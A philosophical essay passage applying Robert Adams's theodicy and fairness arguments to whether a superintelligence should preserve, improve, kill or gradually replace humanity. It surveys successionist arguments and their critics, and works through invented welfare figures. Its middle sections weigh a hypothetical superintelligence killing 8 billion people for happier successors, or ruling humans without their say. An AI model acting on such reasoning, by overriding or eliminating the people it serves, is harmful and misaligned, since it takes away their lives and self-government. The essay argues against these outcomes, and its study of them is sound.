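The second version, in which God aims only at a type of being, is for those who believe that people have free will and that God lacks middle knowledge. Even a trivial choice, such as taking the scenic route to work, may change who is born later, so a God without middle knowledge could not aim at individuals. Vitale argues that beings of our type have a certain biology, psychology and history, and that all three would have been very different without a great deal of suffering. For example, so much of human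 thought is about preventing and coping with danger that people who had always been safe would have had quite different minds.

This may explain why a God who wanted human beings would allow some danger, but not why he would allow so much. If fewer children had died of malaria, human beings would still have been vulnerable and had to be brave. Vitale admits that our biological type might not require some of the worst evils, and appeals to our psychology and history instead. But we could say of any history, however terrible, that people without it would have been a different type, and it is unclear why God should care so much about a type defined this way.

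### The comparison with having children

Vitale supports his theodicy by comparing God with human parents. Parents know that any child they have will suffer seriously and eventually die, but most people think it is often permissible to have children. Vitale argues that God is in a better position than parents because God can offer his creatures eternal happiness and creates them out of love, while people may have children partly to find fulfilment or to have someone to look after them in old age. So anyone who approves of having children has even more reason to approve of God's creating us.

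Someone might reply that parents did not design human reproduction, and it would be unfair to expect them to give it up. Vitale answers that a natural inclination is not much of an excuse, since lying and stealing also come naturally. He adds that God may face a similar constraint, because God could not have brought these people into existence without allowing great suffering.

The comparison does not cover what happens after a child is born. We expect parents to protect their children as well as they can. If a father watches his daughter drown when he could easily save her, he cannot excuse himself by saying that it was permissible to have her. Vitale himself says that we would seriously question the morality of having children if parents could have had the very same children without severe suffering but did not. God apparently had that option for evils that happen after a person's life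 has begun. To excuse God, Vitale has to return to the claim that God may continue his policy for the sake of people who do not yet exist.

### Whether the argument explains why evil exists

Hasker makes a similar argument from past evils, but in a passage that Vitale quotes, he says that it "cannot bear the weight of 'positive theodicy'", meaning that it cannot explain why evil exists or why it is appropriate for God to allow it. If your grandparents met because of a war, you may be unable to complain about the war on your own account, but that does not explain why anyone who could have stopped the war let it go on.

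Adams largely agrees. He thinks theists must believe that God permits evils for the sake of sufficiently great goods, but would be unwise to claim to know in detail what those goods are. He suggests that the existence of creatures like us may be one of them. He also says that showing an evil was necessary for a good end is not enough, because permitting it might still have been unjust or unkind to someone. He intends the argument from identity mainly to help answer this charge of injustice or unkindness.

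Vitale's third condition gives the explanation that Hasker finds missing, which is that God allowed our history because he wanted us. But Vitale relies on God's love to justify more than Adams did in 1972. Nobody suffers when God makes X instead of the best world, whereas on Vitale's account, God chose people whose existence required centuries of war and disease when he could have created others with less suffering.

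Skrzypek thinks the best answer to what makes us worth that suffering is that there can be no informative explanation, because if God loved us for our qualities, or for our part in some larger plan, he would really love those things and not us. Even if that is a good account of love, it does little to answer the people who suffered.

### Suffering for the sake of other people

Skrzypek's main objection is that theodicies based on our origins seem to imply that God treats people who suffer as mere means, because they justify each person's suffering by the existence of people who come later. Skrzypek holds that when God allows someone to suffer, the suffering must do some good for that person. Otherwise God could let a child die of cancer solely for the benefit of others.

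Their defenders might reply that God also wanted the child for her own sake, and allowed earlier people to suffer so that she could exist. She would then be both a means and an end. Skrzypek answers that she is still not an end where her own suffering is concerned. He also points out that these theodicies cannot explain the suffering of the last generation, since nobody will come after them. A defender might say that God will protect the last generation from serious suffering, but few people would find this plausible without an independent reason to believe it.

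Hill, in *Why God Allows Undeserved Horrendous Evil*, defends a theodicy of this kind in one of the hardest cases. He imagines an animal in our evolutionary history whose whole life on earth was bad and full of undeserved suffering, and who died in a forest fire. Hill thinks God would allow even this, partly so that many other creatures can have infinitely good lives, and would give the animal an infinitely good life after its resurrection. On his view, the animal could not have existed if God had never allowed horrendous suffering, and God had not promised to prevent what happened to it.

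So the animal, like Adams's taxpayer, owes its existence to burdens that others bore before it, and it receives far more in return than the taxpayer does. But Grover's dilemma is especially hard to escape here, because an animal that knew only pain would bring very little of its old life into the new one, and it is not obvious that the new life would make up for the old one.

Skrzypek proposes to solve both of his problems with a much stronger claim about identity, which he calls superessentialism. On this view, every event in a person's life is essential to that person, not just the circumstances in which the life began. The child who dies of cancer could therefore not have existed without the cancer and the suffering it caused. Likewise, no one in the last generation could have existed without their suffering.

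Superessentialism brings back much of what Adams found implausible in Leibniz. If it is true, no actual person could have had a better life, but it is also hard to see how anyone could help or harm another person in the ordinary way. A doctor who cures a patient has not made him better off than he would have been, because without the cure the patient would never have existed. A man who breaks someone's leg could likewise say that his victim would not have existed otherwise, so a theory that clears God of harming us in this way would clear the man too.

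## A superintelligence that keeps existing humans rather than replacing them

In his 1979 paper, Adams turned from God's choices to ours and asked what kind of society we should hope for in the distant future. He thought we have no general obligation to aim at the best one, whether judged by total happiness, average happiness or some other measure, although many people would say that is what we should hope for. He said he would much rather the human race survived than have a more excellent species eventually replace it, and he thought "none the worse" of himself for this.

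Adams took the same view of someone who wants Welsh culture or Chinese civilisation to survive, even though she knows that something better could grow with the space and resources it takes up. He argued that a good person makes significant sacrifices for what she loves, and not only for what is best. She may sometimes impose hardship on others as well, where she has a right to. His other example was political liberty. We may rightly be willing to die for it, and to cause others some hardship in defending it, without believing that people are happier in a free society.

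Some people expect a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, and some of them want it to lead to humanity's replacement. Replacement means ending humanity, by killing or by gradual succession, to make room for beings who are supposed to be better or better off. Adams was not writing about AI, and applying his argument to the choice of whether to replace humanity is an extrapolation, because a superintelligence would not be in God's position.

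### What changes when people already exist

God chooses a world before there is anybody to wrong, whereas a superintelligence would arrive in a world that already contained about 8 billion people it had not made.

Suppose a superintelligence could create a race of far happier beings and decides not to. By Adams's reasoning, it has wronged none of them, however good their lives would have been. This applies only to successors it never creates. Any digital mind that already exists, perhaps including the superintelligence itself, could have claims of its own.

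The people alive when the superintelligence makes its choice have claims too. Adams's conditions (4) and (5) concern whether we wrong a creature by creating it, not how we may treat it afterwards. A thirty-year-old woman with a painful disease would still be the same woman if the superintelligence cured her. She is like Cy in W when God could have made X, because she could have been better off without anyone else being worse off. If the superintelligence killed her, it would deprive her of years she would otherwise have lived.

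People who have not yet been conceived, however, could not complain that another policy would have given them better lives, because they would owe their existence to whatever the superintelligence did, like the people of 2140 in Adams's fuel example.

### Four options

The following invented numbers measure welfare over a whole life, and any life above zero is worth living. The same 8 billion humans appear in every row.

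| Option | Humans alive now | Successors | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 8 billion at 60 | None | 480 billion |
| Improve | 8 billion at 80 | None | 640 billion |
| Kill | 8 billion at 30, because they die early | 100 billion at 95 | 9,740 billion |
| Succession | 8 billion at 80, the last humans | 100 billion at 95 | 10,140 billion |

Humans go on having children under Keep and Improve. The totals do not include those children, or any later generations of successors.

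Under Keep, every human could have had 20 more without making anyone worse off. Whether the superintelligence wrongs them depends on whether they have a right to its help. Suppose a rich man lives beside a village and could rid it of malaria with a cheque he would never notice. Some would say he owes the villagers the money, and others that he is merely unkind if he keeps it. The superintelligence would have less excuse than the rich man if it had taken over the land and energy that people could have used to improve their own lives.

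Under Improve, nobody can complain of having only 60, but people might still object to how the superintelligence raised them to 80. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that radical changes to our psychology could destroy our personal identity or other things we value about ourselves. If the superintelligence made people happier by rewriting their personalities, the person at 80 might not be the same person who was at 60, in which case Improve would be hard to distinguish from Kill.

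The same question arises for people who hope to leave their bodies behind. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes wanting AI to succeed us from wanting posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves, perhaps uploaded to computers. Torres thinks either outcome would eliminate our biological species. For Adams's argument, it matters whether you would survive the upload. If you would, this could be a version of Improve, but if the upload is only a copy, you die and a successor has your memories.

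Killing existing humans to replace them would have 8 billion victims. The successors would have good lives, and if killing us was the only way to make room for them, they could not complain about it, just as Adams could not complain on his own behalf about the war that brought his parents together. But their lack of complaint does not excuse the superintelligence. Adams says an act can be unjust or unkind to individuals even if it is necessary for the best total state of affairs.

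Adams's argument about fairness does not undermine our complaint against being replaced. Someone might think it does, because human beings would probably never have evolved if the dinosaurs had not died out. But the argument was about continuing a policy that serves a good end, and nobody killed the dinosaurs to make room for us. Even if somebody had, Adams offered the argument only against the complaint that people suffer unequally, so it does not show that people who owe their lives to a massacre lack a right not to be massacred themselves.

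Under Succession, nobody kills anyone. Suppose people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children, and the figure of 80 already accounts for any sadness they feel about it. The humans alive now do as well as under Improve. The children they might have had never exist, and the successors are very happy. So nobody has a complaint, and the first half of Adams's argument gives us no reason to prefer either outcome.

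Adams considered a similar case, in which a society taxes the childless to keep itself going. He thinks the human race might well be justified in keeping itself going by burdening its members. He tentatively suggests that a member who owes his existence to such a practice may be unfair to the community if he demands that it stop when that suits him.

If we can be unfair to a community, Succession might wrong the human community. But Adams imagines one member demanding something against the interest of the rest. When everyone is content for humanity to end, it is hard to see whose interests would make up the community's. Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong probably has to appeal to love for humanity, or to concern about what kind of society comes after us.

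Some of that concern might not require human descendants. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. A poet who wants someone to read her work in a thousand years might be satisfied if robots read it with understanding, but not if she wants people to still be falling in love, growing old and reading poems about both.

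### The case for replacement

Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, which puts Succession first, Kill second, and Improve and Keep far behind. Succession beats Kill only because the example assumes that nothing is lost by letting humans live out their lives first. If waiting meant more than 4.2 billion fewer successors, Kill would have the higher total. A utilitarian may have practical reasons to distrust anyone who proposes killing 8 billion people, but the sum gives existing people no special claim.

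Shulman and Bostrom explain how the numbers could become so lopsided by describing "super-beneficiaries", beings who are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds could need few resources to run, be quick to copy and experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

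Digital minds might also feel more pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our pains more intense than our pleasures because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal matters nearly so much. A designer could make a mind whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom say that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian should give them everything and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful, though they do not recommend this themselves.

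Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* recommends our extinction. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds like ours in every way that matters morally, and that we can fairly easily avoid giving them our vices and infirmities. They could fall in love and write novels without getting cancer or being cruel. Since our resources are limited, he thinks we should eventually devote them to these beings and bring humanity to an end.

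Shiller rules out force and suicide, and proposes that artificial generations gradually replace human ones, as under Succession. He concludes that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, but leaves open whether it would be a duty. He allows that we may do nothing wrong by carrying on, and that people may have a right to have natural children.

Shiller can therefore accept that humans wrong nobody by continuing to exist, and even that they do nothing wrong. He disagrees with Adams about what the choice would show about us. Shiller sees something selfish in fearing for our species, while Adams thinks a good person may want humanity to continue. Shiller's criticism is much like Plato's charge that a creator who makes something less good than he could must have a flaw in his character.

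Shiller's main premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. In support, he points out that most of us think it wrong to enrich ourselves a little by leaving future generations much worse off, even if different people would have existed otherwise. In such cases we are choosing between a group with more well-being and a group with less, and we cannot say that we raise or lower any particular person's well-being. Shiller concludes that if we have reason to avoid the worse future, we should have a similar reason to pursue the better one.

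Adams can accept the first reason without giving the second as much weight. His chief reason for conserving fuel was a concern for the kind of society our actions lead to, and this concern can come from attachment. A woman who loves her town has a strong reason to stop a factory from poisoning its river, but this does not mean she should support letting the town empty out so that developers can build a finer one. Shiller considers several ways of separating the two reasons, but not this one. He would probably say that the woman's attachment is a bias.

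He also considers the suggestion that we improve human beings instead, but replies that it will probably be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that evolution did not design for our happiness. He adds that humans would still need a lot of food and space. This may be a reason to doubt that Improve could bring us to 95, but it is not a reason to think that our lives at 80 would not be worth continuing.

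Shiller admits that his assumption about consciousness is controversial, and calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds are conscious. If the 100 billion successors feel nothing, Kill produces 240 billion instead of 9,740 billion. Yet someone choosing between Improve and Kill to maximise the expected total would choose Kill if the chance that the successors were conscious was above about 4 per cent. Counting later human generations would raise that threshold. Even so, a superintelligence that relied on this kind of utilitarian calculation could kill everyone without knowing whether the successors would be conscious.

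Other advocates appeal less to happiness. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor". According to a passage Torres quotes from the article, such people think AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. Daniel Faggella is one of the best-known advocates. According to Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Faggella believes we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once held such a view and has since rejected it, though he still finds the arguments compelling.

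It is hard to tell how many people in the industry agree. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes an essay in which David A. Price calls those who accept our replacement "cheerful apocalyptics". In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer). Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reports that many readers took him to mean superintelligence should replace us. Musk did not say in the post what should become of us afterwards.

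The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AIs as our descendants because they inherit our culture, and he doubts that their lack of our DNA matters much.

Hanson appeals to something like parental love. Adams would have little reason to object to someone who loved artificial descendants and wanted them to flourish. But evolved creatures' tendency to indulge their descendants does not show that they ought to. Hanson also says that the descendants most worth indulging are, among other things, those who do least harm to our other descendants, and these include human children. His reasons may support making artificial children, but not letting them crowd out human children.

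### Conserving what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. An art historian might want to save a village church because it is that church, and a villager because her parents were married there. Cohen also held, in less detail, that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

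Adams may prefer the human race because it is his own species, or because he values it as the particular thing it is. A superintelligence could not value us as its own species, but it might have some other tie to us, because we made it or because it learned nearly everything it knew from what we wrote. Or it might value humanity as the particular thing it is, as a historian can value a church she has never prayed in.

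If a superintelligence can love at all, Adams's appeal to love may also suit its choice to keep existing humans better than it suits God's choice of whom to create. It is hard to see how God could have a special love for Cy and Di before they exist. But the humans a superintelligence kept would already exist, so it could come to care about them as a doctor comes to care about patients she has treated for years.

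An appeal of this kind would not move a superintelligence that did not love us. Chakrabarti (2025) updated a letter to future AI systems with such a reader in mind. The letter argues for preserving humanity and the ecosystem that sustains us, and tries not to rely on a human point of view. If its arguments succeed, even an AI that cares only about what is best may have a reason to keep us. Adams claims that an agent who loves us does not need such a reason.

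Cohen's view clearly counts against Kill, which destroys 8 billion valuable beings to make room for others. How it applies to Succession is less clear, since no human dies earlier than under Improve. But Succession does end the human species, along with its languages and ways of life. If these are valuable in their own right, someone who shares Cohen's bias has a reason to preserve them. Adams seems to value Welsh culture in this way, because he wants it to develop as well as survive, and no individual Welsh speaker will live to see most of that development.

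*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) explains the bias differently. We become attached to valuable things in our lives and find it painful to lose them, which gives us a reason to favour a thing that somebody is attached to over one that nobody is. Billions of people are attached to humanity, and nobody is yet attached to the successors. But under Succession, the last humans live and die happily, so this explanation may give us little reason to object. Adams's preference seems to be about what happens to humanity, not only about how anyone will feel.

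Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can explain many of Cohen's examples by saying that historical significance makes a thing more valuable for its own sake. An old church would then be worth more than a perfect copy. A utilitarian willing to count more than welfare might likewise add value for humanity's long history. But the addition would have to be worth 9,500 billion for Improve to equal Succession in our example, and a larger population of successors would soon outweigh it again. Adams denies that a good person must always choose the option with the most value, so his reply does not depend on finding enough extra value in us.

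### How much a good person may give up

Still, it would be strange if no loss were ever too great. A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that the bias he defends is not absolute. In an earlier paper, quoted by Harry (2007) in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen declined to say how far we should honour this bias when it conflicts with other truths. Adams speaks of accepting significant losses but does not say how large they may be. It is easy to understand wanting Welsh culture to survive when something somewhat better could have replaced it, but harder to be sure about giving up 100 billion lives better than any human has ever had.

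We may not have to give up nearly so much. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 0.01 per cent to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. They calculate that a total utilitarian would find the third about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

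In our example, suppose that keeping 8 billion humans at 80 takes 0.01 per cent of the successors' resources, so that there are 10 million fewer successors. The total is then about 10,139 billion, against 10,140 billion for Succession. A superintelligence that had to create the best outcome would refuse us even this small share if it could create slightly more welfare without us, whereas one that was free to favour what it loved could let us keep it. So even if Adams's permission covered only very small losses of welfare, it might be enough to save us.

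Shulman and Bostrom think it would be hard to ensure that a large and capable population of digital minds kept respecting the arrangement. One approach would be to create mostly minds who wanted to uphold it, but then we would have to ask whether we may design people to consent to our privileges. They compare the arrangement to how we protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

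### What critics of succession add

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* discusses why people find replacement attractive. Kulveit suggests that people can relieve the pain of thinking about AI and its dangers by adopting an ideology on which our replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. This is a good reason to be suspicious if we are persuaded very easily. But it does not show that Shiller's argument fails, and a successionist could equally say that fear of death makes us cling to our species.

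In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently and regards this as much better than everyone dying. She objects that even such optimistic visions leave little room for people to determine their own lives. Her concern applies to both Keep and Improve, because a superintelligence could raise everyone to 80 and still make every important decision for them.

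If Adams is right that we may make sacrifices to defend our liberties without believing they make us happier, people may reasonably prefer governing themselves at a well-being level of 60 to having a superintelligence govern them at 80. A superintelligence that forced the higher level on them might wrong them, even though it had made them better off.

Cohen's bias might also be a reason to hesitate about Improve. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, considered whether the bias raises a new challenge to human enhancement technologies. If we should value people as they are, perhaps we should hesitate to make them much cleverer or more cheerful. But the woman with a painful disease can value herself as she is and still want to be rid of the disease. The bias seems a better reason to let people choose their own improvements than to leave them all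 at 60.

### The charge of species bias

Shiller says that attachment to our own existence leads to well-known biases in favour of our sex, race or species. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether privileging humans over digital minds would be like believing in racial supremacy. They note that people once used arguments for favouring their own kind to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

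The comparison is serious if the digital minds already exist. If a digital mind could suffer and make plans as we can, our love of humanity would not justify switching it off to save electricity for a garden fountain. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether we may give more to members of our own communities, as most states do for their citizens. They reply that these communities could include digital minds who work beside us and advise us, and who might be closer to us than distant human strangers.

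If Adams is right about merely possible beings, humans who keep having children don't discriminate against or oppress artificial successors by never creating them. But this doesn't completely answer the charge of discrimination. If a man hopes that only people of his own race will be born in future, we think his hope reveals something ugly in him, even if nobody ever acts on it and it harms no one. Shiller could say the same of Adams's preference for humans.

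Unlike the racist's hope, which usually comes from contempt for people who already exist, Adams's preference need not come from contempt for anyone, and he grants that the other species would be more excellent. A woman who wants her grandchildren to speak Welsh does not have to think less of English speakers, and we can test whether she does by how she treats them. Similarly, we could test someone's love for humanity by how she would treat a digital mind. If she would respect its interests, it is much harder to accuse her of prejudice for hoping that there will always be human beings.

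She can defend her hope only by saying that she sees much to love in human beings and does not need to know whether something better could take their place. She cannot say that humans deserve to continue because they are human, since that would make belonging to our species a kind of merit, and grace does not depend on merit. Shiller ends his paper by saying that we need only "the grace to step out of the way", by which he means the good manners to make room for our betters. Adams's grace is almost the opposite, since a gracious person does not love people less because better ones are possible.

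### A permission and not a duty

Adams defends a preference for humanity but does not say that everyone must share it. A gracious God could have created the best possible creatures, and a good person could presumably hope for artificial successors. So Adams's argument can help defend a superintelligence that chooses Improve, but it is not an objection to one that chooses Succession with everyone's free consent. The objection to Kill is based on the rights of the people it would kill, and it would hold even if Adams were wrong about God.

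Adams also allows that people alive now may have to make sacrifices for the distant future, such as conserving fuel. A superintelligence might therefore be justified in leaving us somewhat below 80 for the sake of a good future society.

An advocate of replacement could use this too. If a community may tax a childless man to keep itself going, perhaps it may also tax people who dislike robots to pay for artificial descendants, provided that its members love the prospect and the burden is fair. Adams's principle leaves open which future we should love, but it limits what we may do for the sake of that love, because we may burden others only where we have a right to.

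A superintelligence probably would not have such a right over us. Adams's society consists of people who share its benefits and burdens, and who have presumably had some say in its taxes. Greater intelligence alone would not give a superintelligence this standing, and loving us would not give it the right. If humans freely decided to have no more children, a superintelligence that loved humanity could try to persuade them otherwise, but it would have no right to force them to have children just so that it would still have a humanity to love.
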